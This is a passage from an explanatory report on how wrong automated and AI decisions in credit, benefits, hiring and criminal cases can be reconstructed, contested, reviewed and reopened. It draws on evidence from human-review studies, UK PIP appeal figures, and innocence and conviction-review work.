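Reconstruction is harder when the system is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. An ordinary scoring model returns the same score for the same inputs. A language model writes its answer in small pieces and usually picks each piece partly at random, so the same file can lead to a refusal in one run and an acceptance in the next. The investigator needs the original output because a later run may not reproduce it. She also needs the settings that control the randomness and everything the model received, including the deployer's instructions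 and any documents the system looked up.

When a model's answer can vary between runs, rerunning it shows only how likely each answer is. Suppose an investigator runs the same file 100 times and the model refuses the applicant 30 times. Her original refusal depended largely on luck, and that alone is a reason to reconsider it. If the model instead accepts her in all 20 of 20 reruns, it might still refuse her up to about 14% of the time, since a model with that refusal rate would accept her 20 times in a row about once in 20 attempts. So the reruns would not prove that the original refusal was a malfunction.

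Testing whether a false entry affected the decision also takes many runs. If the model refuses 80% of the time with the stray missed payment and 10% without it, the entry almost certainly mattered, but a single changed answer would show very little. The investigator can't run these tests if the provider has withdrawn that version of the model. Asking the model why it refused is a poor substitute, because it will generate a new explanation that may not match what caused the refusal.

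### Who decided, and who has the file

An applicant has to know whom to ask for records. On 7 October 2026 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued two decisions about an employee of the postal company Poste Italiane who had applied through a portal for a BancoPosta loan from Deutsche Bank. Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds* (2026) describes her complaint. She said that in refusing the loan, the bank had entered her existing debts and net income in a platform it shared with Poste, where Poste staff who handled loans could read them.

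The bank told the Garante that applicants receive only the final outcome, through Poste, and not the credit analysis, which stays between the two companies. A free-text field lets the bank tell Poste why it refused, so that Poste can explain the refusal. By this account, the bank made the decision, Poste delivered it, and each held part of the file. Their contracts described each company as handling data on the other's behalf, but the Garante found that both were independently responsible for the data and that each should have named the other as a recipient in its privacy notice. It fined Poste €48,000 and the bank €33,000, and gave the bank six months to revise its notice.

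A proper notice would at least have told the applicant that a second company had her data. The Garante did not find that software had made any decision, and it did not assess whether she got adequate reasons. Both companies erased her data during the investigation. She had asked for erasure, among other things, but someone who wants to contest a refusal should get a copy of the file first, because nobody can reconstruct the decision once the inputs are gone.

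### Who has to prove it

When even a good investigation leaves a dispute unclear, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. In a civil court that is normally the person who sues, so someone refused a loan has to prove her case against the lender. In a criminal trial the prosecution has to prove guilt, but courts in England and Wales presume that computers work correctly, which gives the prosecution some help.

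The law used to be stricter. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone relying on a computer-produced document had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made it inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the contents. The Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law, recommended repeal in 1997, concluding that the section "serves no useful purpose", as quoted in the Law Society Gazette. The presumption replaced section 69 in 2000. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a defendant can rebut it by showing that the software may not have been working correctly, and the burden then shifts to whoever relies on the evidence. Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, said the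 presumption applies in civil as well as criminal law in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, so it could also matter in a dispute over a loan or a benefit.

Showing that a system "may not have been working" is often difficult because the evidence of a fault is usually inside the system. Hundreds of sub-postmasters faced this problem and were wrongly convicted when the Post Office relied on Horizon, an accounting program with no AI in it.

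Reform has been slow. IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) recounts that a group of experts sent the ministry recommendations in November 2020, at its request. In January 2025 the ministry issued a call for evidence on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. The ministry proposed that any reform should cover software-generated evidence, including the output of AI and algorithms, but not material that a device merely captures, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readouts. The call closed on 15 April 2025, and the ministry promised a summary of the responses. Almost a year later Lord Keen, speaking for the opposition, was still asking what had come of the call, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

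In that debate, on 10 March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption. Under her amendment, courts could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment after talks with the minister. Parallel Parliament records that Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, left a meeting with the impression that the minister would act through court rules instead. On 1 May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers. Its *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes the draft as encouraging compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence, which is much less than reversing the presumption. Even this smaller change had not been made by October. The committee's *The Criminal Procedure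 (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, did not change the part on hearsay, where the draft belonged.

Bringing back section 69 might help the next victim of a faulty accounting system, but it would help less with AI. A credit model that predicts badly, or a face search that returns a lookalike, can run exactly as its developers designed it. The lender or prosecutor could prove that the computer was operating properly and still have a wrong answer. A party relying on the output of such a system should also have to show how often that output is wrong. PROBabLE Futures, a research project that answered the ministry's call, proposes something close to this: developers and prosecutors should prove reliability, and prosecutors should acknowledge that the errors of such technology can be evidence in the defendant's favour.

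The main argument for putting the burden on the deployer is that it has better access to the evidence. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* argues that the evidence needed for a rebuttal is unlikely to be available to someone without access to the system. According to Parallel Parliament, Kidron asked the minister in March how a person can assert her case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. The deployer chose the software, holds the file and can easily keep a log, and it has more reason to keep one if a missing log counts against it. There is also some foreign precedent. Arbuthnot told the Lords that, by the minister's own account, France, Germany and India all demand more proof that computer evidence is reliable, and their criminal courts still function. This is a second-hand summary of three quite different legal systems, so it shows at most that stricter rules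 are possible.

The case against dropping the presumption that computers work correctly is mostly about the time and work it would take. Harold Thimbleby, a computer scientist who criticises the presumption, grants in *Law reform driven by understanding computers* that it speeds up litigation by sparing courts a technical examination of each system. Almost every criminal case now involves computer evidence, and in April 2024 the government objected that changing the burden could "impede the work of the Crown Prosecution Service", a remark Baroness Kidron quotes in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*. She answered that evidence so widespread should not be above the law. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee had similar worries to the government's. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) mention "potentially severe consequences" if someone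 had to establish in every case that the computer worked.

Shifting the burden of proof also causes errors. Suppose 1,000 people challenge a lender's refusals, 300 of them rightly, and the records are too poor to tell which. If the applicants bear the burden, the 300 wrong refusals stand. If the lender bears it, all 1,000 people get loans, including 700 whom it had good reason to refuse, some of whom will default and end up worse off. The case for shifting the burden is stronger for benefits, because wrongly stopping someone's only income usually does more harm than overpaying them for a few weeks.

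The cost objection is strong against a rule that requires proof every time, but much weaker against Chakrabarti's version, which requires it only after a reasonable challenge. Few people challenge decisions now, as the insurance figures show, though more would if challenges became easier to win. Still, under a sensible rule, the person would probably have to give a specific reason to doubt the decision, such as a disputed entry or a lookalike match, and the deployer would then have to produce its records and justify the result. A deployer without records would sometimes lose even when its decision had been right, but it could avoid that by keeping them.

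## When does human review correct errors?

Even a complaint with good evidence needs a reviewer who is able and willing to act on it. How often complaints get one determines the share of wronged complainants who win, which is the last of the three shares in the formula for complaints.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs authority to change the decision. The staff who answered Mary Louis lacked it, as do assessors in Australia who cannot override an aged-care tool. An appeal open to everyone can still achieve nothing. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) counts a forum with unrealistic standards or no remedies as a failure of contestation.

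The reviewer also needs facts from outside the file. If she sees only the entries that produced the score, she can't tell that a missed payment was recorded by mistake. People can add a lot when they have information the model lacks. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises a randomised trial of algorithm-assisted student advising at Georgia State University, in which advisers plausibly relied on such information in about two-thirds of their interventions.

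Reviewers also need enough time to find errors, as debt cases in a Los Angeles court show, although these cases did not involve AI. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and court attorneys check the request against more than a dozen legal requirements. According to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), the attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, and the average file has 55 pages. The researchers' assistants took 14 minutes to apply the guidelines to a case. The researchers found that 4% of 188 judgments had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a claim filed too late, and that another 10% should have been for less money. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had defects of the most serious kind. Only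 6% of defendants in the court's debt cases respond, so there is usually no defendant to point out a mistake.

A reviewer is independent if they did not make the first decision and do not answer to the person who did. For private companies, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) suggests a structurally separate appeal unit, with an outside ombudsman, tribunal or regulator above it.

Finally, the reviewer needs a standard of review, a rule for how much evidence is needed to change the decision. Huang and Grote distinguish information sufficient to start a review from information sufficient to overturn the decision. For example, disagreement among equally good models can be enough to start a review but not enough to overturn the decision. An organisation that requires enough evidence to overturn a decision before it reviews the case turns away people whose best evidence is in the organisation's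 own records.

### Deciding afresh or checking the first decision

A reviewer can decide the case afresh, or only check whether the first decision was reasonable. Suppose a benefit goes to people who cannot walk 50 metres. An assessor watched a claimant cross a room, concluded that she could walk 50 metres, and refused her claim. The reviewer reads a letter from her doctor and thinks it 70% likely that she can't. He awards the benefit if he is deciding afresh, but probably leaves the refusal in place if he is only checking for reasonableness, because a sensible assessor could have made the same decision.

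Checking the first decider's reasoning is cheaper than deciding the case again, and it stops a decision from changing whenever a new official would have weighed the evidence slightly differently. But it finds only errors that show up in that reasoning, so it is poorly suited to catching bad predictions from a model that is running exactly as designed.

Britain has both kinds of review for similar disability benefits. In Scotland, a claimant who disagrees with a decision on Adult Disability Payment can ask for a redetermination, which is a fresh decision. In England and Wales, where the equivalent benefit is Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a claimant must first ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for a mandatory reconsideration. The Scottish Commission on Social Security's *Literature Review* notes that officials doing a reconsideration rely on the original assessment. Either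 review can lower an award, which gives people with a partial award a reason not to request one.

### When people check software's advice

Laws often allow governments to use an algorithm if a human oversees it. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) pointed out that legislators had assumed this protects people without examining whether it does. He argued that if people cannot oversee algorithms as intended, these policies make things worse, because they reduce scrutiny of the algorithms without fixing their faults.

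To reduce errors, a reviewer has to reverse wrong decisions much more readily than right ones. Let e be the share of reviewed decisions that are wrong, h the share of wrong decisions she reverses, and f the share of correct decisions she reverses by mistake. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

**e × h > (1 − e) × f**

The hypothetical agency made 100,000 decisions, 4% of them wrong. A reviewer who checked them all and reversed 10% at random would fix 400 errors and create 9,600. To fix more errors than she created, she would have to reverse wrong decisions at more than 24 times the rate of correct ones. Of the 500 people who challenged their decisions, 160 had been wronged, so if she reviewed only those challenges, she would need a ratio of only a little over two. Reviewing complaints is therefore much easier than supervising every output, although a careless reviewer can do net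 harm in either role.

In the largest recent experiment on human review, participants often overrode the AI but were no more likely to do so when its advice was biased. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from a discriminatory AI and others from one programmed to be fair. Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased, according to the team's conference summary. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their choices but not bias by nationality. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

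Experienced people are slightly better at catching AI errors. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) gave tutors and members of the public AI labels for decisions about teaching. When the label was wrong, tutors answered incorrectly 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. Participants who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, the kind an organisation would pass to a person. The better of two forms of AI help raised human accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, a gain that could have been chance.

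Field evidence is more encouraging. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial (N = 4,681) with child protection workers who choose which reports to investigate. Giving them a risk-prediction tool reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, and the workers did not follow its predictions mechanically. Grimon and Mills calculate that workers and algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone. These results probably differ from those in the laboratory because child protection workers know things about a family that the tool does not, whereas participants in experiments usually have little information that the AI lacks.

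Judges also depart from algorithms quite often. In one trial that *Man and machine* (2026) reviews, they followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. Some judges did better than the algorithm. But in sentencing, race was one factor that predicted when judges departed from the advice, so a high override rate does not by itself show that review is working well.

Nearly all these studies test people making a first decision with help from software. Someone hearing an appeal also has a complainant telling them what went wrong, which should make an error easier to find.

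### What makes reviewers more careful

Adding an explanation to the software's output often fails to help reviewers catch errors. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. A reviewer can quickly check a missed payment against a bank statement, but cannot quickly check whether a model gives housing vouchers the right weight. The effect of explanations also depends on the type of task. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), adding an explanation to an AI's answer made people more confident but no more accurate. On questions from the law school admission test, however, explanations from a language model helped people recover from the AI's errors more than other formats did.

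Another approach is to make the reviewer commit to an answer before she sees the software's. *AI Watchdog* reports that in one-off decisions, such measures, known as cognitive forcing, reduce over-reliance more reliably than explanations do. But in a study with 373 participants, three versions of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

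A promising variant is to hide the AI's verdict from the reviewer entirely. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways of helping people check factual claims. Some displays helped most when the AI was right but also did the most harm when it was wrong, so they brought no overall gain. Showing only the evidence the AI had collected, alongside search results, improved accuracy when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. This suggests that an appeal reviewer should get the documents first and see the original score only after reaching her own view.

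Reviewers also need to be free to say they can't tell. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with AI advice were less likely to withhold judgement, even when the advice was wrong. Paying them for accuracy made them more likely to override the advice, but they still withheld judgement less often than people without AI. A reviewer who feels obliged to answer may not ask for evidence, such as a payslip, that would settle the case.

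### Employers who thought people were deciding

Between March 2025 and January 2026, more than 30 employers voluntarily described their hiring tools to Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were "likely relying on solely automated decisions" for part of the process. Some had classified their tools as decision support when the tools could be making the decisions. DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026) overstates this finding by attributing the mistake to "most employers", as the ICO gives no number. The ICO did not audit the employers or study what happened to candidates, so its report cannot show how many people employers wrongly rejected.

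The problem was greatest in rejections, according to ICO's *Key findings*. One company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 places and has eligible candidates take a personality assessment. A recruiter who spent even four minutes on each application, as the Los Angeles attorneys do, would need 667 hours, or about four months of full-time work. Employers buy these tools to avoid that work, so they have a strong incentive to look closely only at the candidates who pass.

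Employers that did not think they were making automated decisions had not given candidates the safeguards the law requires for such decisions. Many did have ordinary procedures for contesting a recruitment decision, which the ICO called a good basis to build on. The legal publisher Chambers says employers can comply either by accepting that the decisions are automated and providing the safeguards, or by giving a person a genuine role in every decision. The first option is more realistic for a company with 10,000 applicants, and it means reviewers can spend their time on the cases that someone disputes.

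### Whether an appeal feels fair

People like being able to appeal, but that is little evidence of whether appeals work. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices between pairs of hypothetical hiring systems. The systems varied at random in features including who decided, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and whether applicants could appeal to a human.

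| Change to the system | Rise in the chance that a job seeker chose it |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| A human takes part in the decision | 27.2 points |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 points |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 points |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 points |

Participants valued an appeal about as much in a system that wrongly rejects 10% of good candidates as in one that wrongly rejects 30%, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than three points in either direction. If participants valued appeals only for correcting errors, they should have valued them more in the system with more errors. However, the researchers had not told them how often appeals succeeded, so some may have assumed that appeals rarely do. Participants were also making choices on a screen, and no system had just rejected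 them.

Wang and colleagues cite research in which people felt a decision was fairer when they had a say, even if it came too late to change the outcome. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a study in which the ability to contest a decision made it seem fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect. An organisation could therefore add an appeal process that corrects almost nothing and still seem fairer, at least until people learn how their appeals end. It would have to test its reviewers on cases with known answers to find out how well they correct errors.

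### Reconsideration and appeal in disability benefits

PIP has the best public figures for comparing internal with external review. Officials make PIP decisions after a health professional's assessment, so the figures don't cover AI decisions. A claimant who disputes a decision first asks the DWP to reconsider and can then appeal to an independent tribunal. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) tracks decisions made after an assessment between January 2021 and December 2025. "Award reviews" here are new decisions about people who already receive the benefit.

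| | First decisions on a claim | Award reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 3.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Claimant asked for reconsideration | 20% | 12% |
| Completed reconsiderations that changed the award | 16% | 28% |
| Completed reconsiderations that led to an appeal | 34% | 37% |
| Appeals in which the DWP gave way before the hearing | 19% | 45% |
| Decisions overturned, of those the tribunal heard | 65% | 80% |
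| Decisions overturned at a hearing, of all decisions | 3% | 1% |

The latest quarterly figures are similar. The DWP changed the award in 26% of the reconsiderations it completed between February and April 2026, a figure that also covers claims it had refused before any assessment. Tribunals overturned 67% of the PIP decisions they heard between April and June, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026).

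The tribunal's share can look very large or very small depending on the denominator. UK Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) records that when a peer asked in November 2026 what proportion of PIP assessments tribunals overturn, the government answered 3%. That figure is correct, but it leaves out decisions the DWP changed itself. Reconsideration changed about 110,000 first decisions. After that, the DWP conceded roughly 48,000 appeals and tribunals overturned about 108,000 decisions. Together these come to more than 7% of first decisions, though this counts people twice if they won a little at reconsideration and more on appeal.

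By this estimate, more decisions changed after the internal review than during it. This strongly suggests, but does not prove, that reconsideration misses many errors, because the tribunal may have evidence that the DWP never saw. Also, everyone who asks gets a reconsideration, but the tribunal sees only those who chose to continue, many of whom probably have strong cases. As with insurance appeals, the 65% is no evidence about the four in five claimants who never asked for a reconsideration. A fair test would give a tribunal a random sample of the refusals that the DWP had upheld, with the same papers the DWP had.

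The appeals that the DWP conceded are in some ways more informative than the ones it lost. In 45% of appeals over award reviews, the DWP changed its decision before the hearing, even though it had just reconsidered it. New evidence may explain some of these reversals, but the DWP could often have asked for it earlier. In 2019 it began contacting claimants for more evidence at the reconsideration stage, and the share of awards it changed rose from 23% in January to 39% in December. There was no comparison group, and the share has since fallen back, but we would expect such a rise if reviewers had lacked information.

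The tribunal is independent but slower than internal review. In April 2026 the median reconsideration of a new claim took 43 days. Social security appeals that ended between April and June had taken 37 weeks on average, and 129,000 were waiting. Internal review is worth improving even if tribunals are better at finding errors, because few people can comfortably wait more than eight months for money they need now.

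Cook County, Illinois, has a similar two-stage system for homes that an algorithm values for property tax. Owners can appeal to the assessor's office that issued the valuation and then to a separate Board of Review, or go straight to the board. *Fairness Drift* (2026) reports that about 4% of properties with no appeal to the assessor get a reduction from the board each year, so the assessor's records would not include those corrections.

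### Using AI to review decisions

The best argument for using AI in reviews is that human reviewers have too little time. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant for the Los Angeles court that checks each legal requirement and quotes the supporting passage from the file. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it. Students with the assistant judged requirements correctly 5.3 percentage points more often on average and took 26% less time. They caught most, but not all, of its wrong recommendations. The quoted passages probably helped, since checking a quoted date is much faster than finding it in 55 pages.

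The gains varied by type of error. With the assistant, students caught 94% of the cases in which the creditor had asked for too much, compared with 61% without it. For defects that should have prevented any judgment, the rates were 82% and 73%, but there were only 11 such cases, so the difference is a single case. The students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, which made the unassisted group a tougher comparison than hurried court staff would be. The assistant ran on GPT-4.1, and a version using a newer, more capable model might well do better.

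The case against automated review is partly about dignity, since someone who complains that a machine misjudged them is unlikely to feel heard by another machine. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) questions the assumption that human review suits algorithmic decisions, because existing appeal procedures were designed around human errors. But it also predicts that technological review would meet the same objections as the original decision, including that it fails to treat people as individuals.

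A second model may also not be an independent check, because it may share the first one's data and mistakes. The debt cases were favourable to AI in this respect because the documents contained an answer for each requirement, but there may be no document that shows whether a claimant can walk 50 metres on a bad day.

AI is better suited to finding cases for review than to deciding them. It could search past refusals for cases that resemble successful appeals, and collect the evidence for a person who would decide each case from scratch. If the AI flagged a refusal that was correct, that person would lose a few minutes. The greater danger is that staff would assume all the unflagged refusals were correct, so the organisation would still need people to check a random sample of them.

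## What do innocence projects and conviction review units teach?

Once appeals run out or their deadlines pass, a wrong decision usually stands unless someone reopens it. Criminal justice has long experience of reopening cases. Non-profit innocence organisations, conviction integrity units inside prosecutors' offices, and state commissions all reinvestigate old convictions. These convictions rest mostly on witnesses, confessions and laboratory tests, not AI. But anyone who reopens AI decisions will face some of the same problems, such as missing records and far more requests than investigators can handle.

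### From application to court

An innocence organisation represents convicted people for free. The best known is the Innocence Project in New York, whose staff review about 2,000 requests a year, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. When they take a case, they look for evidence that the trial court never saw, then ask a judge to overturn the conviction. If the judge agrees, prosecutors can appeal, retry the case or drop the charges.

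Sandra Hemme's case went through nearly all of this. She confessed to a 1980 murder in Missouri while heavily medicated in a psychiatric hospital, and nothing else connected her to the crime. Police had evidence pointing to one of their own officers, but her lawyers did not get it before her trial. Decades later the Innocence Project sought DNA tests but found that almost no physical evidence survived. Its lawyers investigated by other means and filed a petition in February 2023. A judge heard the evidence in January 2024 and overturned the conviction, after Hemme had served 43 years. The state appealed and lost, then let its deadline for seeking a retrial pass, and the case ended that December.

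A conviction integrity unit is a team of prosecutors and investigators who re-examine their own office's convictions. They can start from the prosecution's file, which an outside lawyer may struggle to obtain. If they conclude a conviction is unsound, the office can support the prisoner's request in court instead of opposing it, though a judge still has to agree. There were 33 units in 2017, up from a handful in 2011, according to NBC News' *More exonerations are driven by police and prosecutor misconduct*.

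North Carolina has a neutral state agency for the same work, the Innocence Inquiry Commission. A prisoner sends it a questionnaire, and the director decides within two weeks whether the claim meets the legal criteria, above all whether there is new evidence of innocence. Staff then search for evidence, interview witnesses and pay for DNA tests. If the case looks strong, it goes to a hearing before the commissioners, who include a judge, a prosecutor, a defence lawyer, a sheriff and a victims' advocate. The commissioners can send the case to three judges, who exonerate the prisoner only on clear and convincing evidence of innocence.

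The Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland, refers a case to an appeal court if it sees a "real possibility" that the court would quash the conviction or reduce the sentence. It cannot overturn a conviction itself. Applicants must normally have appealed already, and staff first screen out most of the 41% of applicants who have not. A case review manager investigates the remaining cases and can demand documents from any public body, or ask a court to order a private body to hand them over. Independent commissioners then decide whether to refer each case.

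| Body | Requests | Results | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocence Project | About 2,000 a year | Two exonerations in its 2025 report | Hemme's case took 22 months in court |
| US conviction integrity units | The national registry doesn't count them | Helped with 62 exonerations in 2024 | Varies by office |
| North Carolina commission | 236 in 2025, 4,296 since 2007 | 16 exonerations since 2007 | About $1.6 million a year |
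| CCRC | 1,841 in 2025–26 | 45 referrals; courts allowed 22 of 28 appeals | Detailed reviews average 46 weeks; £10.6 million a year |

The North Carolina figures are mostly from the North Carolina Innocence Inquiry Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), and the British ones from the CCRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026). Very few applications succeed. North Carolina has exonerated about one person for every 270 claims, and the CCRC referred 3% of the 1,463 cases it completed. A failed application doesn't show that the conviction was right. The North Carolina commission rejects more than 60% of cases because the evidence is not new, concerns only procedure, or is not reliable enough to establish innocence, so an innocent person without new evidence would be rejected. The CCRC's 79% success rate in court covers only cases it had already judged likely to succeed.

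### Why exonerations do not measure the error rate

Three American universities run the National Registry of Exonerations, a public record of people cleared after conviction. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 147 exonerations in 2024. Innocence organisations took part in 53 and conviction integrity units in 62. They worked together on 22, so 93 exonerations, or 63%, involved at least one. The registry's data can't establish how many of those 93 people would have cleared their names without this help. The 147 people cleared had lost an average of 13.5 years to imprisonment.

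The National Registry of Exonerations had found 97 exonerations for 2025 by 6 April 2026, the lowest total in any of its annual reports since 2013. The registry says the number will rise as it discovers more cases (quoted in Levy, *National Registry of Exonerations*, 2026). It has already added 11 exonerations to its 2024 count. Officials had committed misconduct in 70 of the 97 cases, according to an extract in Levy's *April 29; National Registry* (2026).

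It would be a mistake to read either total as a measure of how often courts convict innocent people. As with complaints, the number of errors corrected is a product:

**exonerations = wrongful convictions × share someone reinvestigates × share a court overturns**

The registry counts only the wrongful convictions that end in exoneration. If reinvestigation and a court ruling together catch one wrongful conviction in ten, 147 exonerations imply 1,470 wrongful convictions, and if they catch one in a hundred, 14,700. Levy's *National Registry of Exonerations Annual Report* (2025) quotes Samuel Gross, who co-founded the registry, as saying that exonerations "merely point to a much larger number of tragedies".

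The share of convictions that get reinvestigated also differs by crime. Murder accounts for 39% of all exonerations since 1989 and drug crimes for less than half that share, although American courts convict far more people of drug crimes. This is probably because lawyers who can take few cases choose people serving life sentences, while people with short drug sentences leave prison before anyone could finish an investigation.

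Changes over time are no easier to interpret. The registry recorded a peak in exonerations in 2022, when 99 people in Chicago's Cook County were cleared of drug crimes, mostly because investigators had discovered that a police sergeant, Ronald Watts, and his officers planted drugs and weapons. Courts had convicted these people years earlier, so exonerations rose because old errors were found, not because courts were making more new ones. A company that starts looking for its own wrong decisions should expect its count of known errors to rise for the same reason.

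### Two drug-laboratory cases

In Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, people charged with drug possession often pleaded guilty before the laboratory had tested what police took from them. Pleading guilty can be sensible even for an innocent person if the alternative is waiting in jail for the result. The laboratory tested the samples after the convictions, and the county's conviction integrity unit discovered that scores of people had pleaded guilty to possessing something that was not an illegal drug. Courts cleared nearly 200 of these defendants in the four years to 2016 according to the registry's 2024 report, or nearly 140 according to its 2025 report.

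Each of these people had a test result that settled the question, so they did not have to persuade anyone that a witness had lied. The laboratory produced the result whether or not the defendant had complained. The unit matched results with convictions and took the mismatches to court. A similar check is possible for some AI decisions, when a fact that the software tried to predict or infer becomes known later. For example, a benefit office that stopped payments because software inferred undeclared earnings could compare those cases with tax records at the end of the year.

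Massachusetts had a harder problem because the tests themselves were suspect. Annie Dookhan, a chemist at a state laboratory, had committed misconduct in her work on drug samples. The ACLU, which brought the main lawsuit, counted about 24,000 affected cases, one in six of the state's drug convictions over the period. Retesting could not resolve all of them, and nobody could say which of those convicted had really possessed drugs.

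The state's highest court, the Supreme Judicial Court, first tried to handle the cases one at a time. To make this easier for defendants, it presumed that Dookhan had committed misconduct in every case where she had signed the drug certificate. In May 2015 it also ruled that defendants could challenge their convictions without risking a heavier punishment. Prosecutors then had to list the people affected and notify them. They sent about 21,000 notices, and very few people responded.

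The ACLU and the public defenders argued that the Supreme Judicial Court should throw out all the convictions together, since people could not get a timely hearing if each had to bring a case. In January 2017, the court refused this "global remedy" in *Bridgeman v. Dist. Attorney for the Suffolk Dist*, but it required prosecutors to act first by permanently dismissing every case they would not or could not prosecute again. The remaining defendants would then get a better notice, and those who wanted to challenge their convictions but could not afford a lawyer would get one.

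Prosecutors had three months to decide which cases to keep. In Boston, the district attorney kept about 1.5% of his office's cases, involving 117 defendants, according to the Suffolk County District Attorney's *DA Conley to Focus Resources Only On Most Serious Cases, Defendants* (2017). The Supreme Judicial Court announced the dismissal of 21,587 cases across the state in a press release (2017). A judge then wrote to the people affected, explaining in plain language which convictions had been thrown out and why.

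Under the old procedure, a conviction stood unless the defendant acted to challenge it. Once prosecutors had to act to keep each conviction, the same prosecutors who had defended these convictions for years gave up about nine in ten of them.

### Case by case or all at once

Reviewing each case sorts the wrong decisions from the right ones, but it is slow and expensive. Reversing a whole class is quick, but it also reverses decisions that were correct. Which is better depends on the stakes. For a case in the affected class, let w be the chance that the decision was wrong, H the harm of leaving a wrong decision in place, G the harm of reversing a correct one, and k the cost of a review that reliably finds the answer. The expected costs are:

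- leave the decision alone: **w × H**
- reverse it without review: **(1 − w) × G**
- review it: **k**

Suppose a faulty rule led an agency to refuse 10,000 people a £300 payment, and half of the refusals were wrong. Reviewing a case costs £200. If going without the payment harms an entitled person twice as much as a wrong payment harms the public, the harm from a wrong refusal (H) is £600 and the harm from a wrong payment (G) is £300. The average cost per case is then £300 for leaving the refusal in place, £200 for reviewing it, and £150 for paying without review, so the agency should pay everyone. If the payment were £3,000, paying without review would cost £1,500 per case on average, compared with £200 for a review, so the agency should review each case.

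This comparison helps explain why the two laboratory cases ended differently, although harm can't be measured so neatly in pounds and reviews are sometimes wrong. In Harris County, k was low because the test results already existed. In Massachusetts, k was very high. G was low for most defendants there because they had probably finished their sentences, although a criminal record could still keep them from getting jobs or housing.

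This calculation also leaves out that dismissing a class of cases doesn't establish who was innocent. The judge's letter in Massachusetts told people that their convictions were gone, but not that they had been innocent. People who had never possessed drugs got the same letter as people who had, whereas in Harris County an innocent person came away with proof of innocence.

The Massachusetts procedure had another weakness in how prosecutors chose which convictions to keep. The Boston district attorney justified keeping those of the 117 defendants by pointing out that they together had more than 1,700 convictions for violent crimes or weapons offences. Their records were a reason to spend scarce effort on them, but not evidence that Dookhan had tested their samples properly. A bank reviewing a faulty fraud model could make the same mistake by reopening every account except those of customers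 it already distrusts.

### Who reviews the reviewers

Conviction integrity units have a conflict of interest because they investigate their own colleagues. Prison Legal News' *Rejected by Conviction Integrity Unit, 27 New York Prisoners Exonerated Anyway* (2025) identified 27 people who cleared their names after a unit had turned them down. This is good evidence that units miss real errors, but it can't show how often they do without the number of people they correctly turned down.

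Defenders of conviction review units argue that insiders have advantages in finding errors. Gross told NBC News that the units are more willing than others to look for misconduct and admit it, and the law professor Brandon Garrett said that they can see files that defence lawyers often cannot. The 2024 exoneration figures offer some support, since units took part in more exonerations that year than innocence organisations did.

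Some judges have the opposite worry, that prosecutors agree too easily to overturn convictions. *Exoneration Common Usage Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes *Brown*, a ruling in which the majority criticised a district attorney's office for presenting its cases as exonerations when the people were not always innocent. But a conviction can be unsound even if nobody has proved the person innocent, for example if prosecutors hid evidence that might have changed the verdict. Registry records show hidden evidence in 95 of the 147 exonerations of 2024. Both criticisms are reasons to have someone outside the office check its decisions to reopen cases as well as its refusals.

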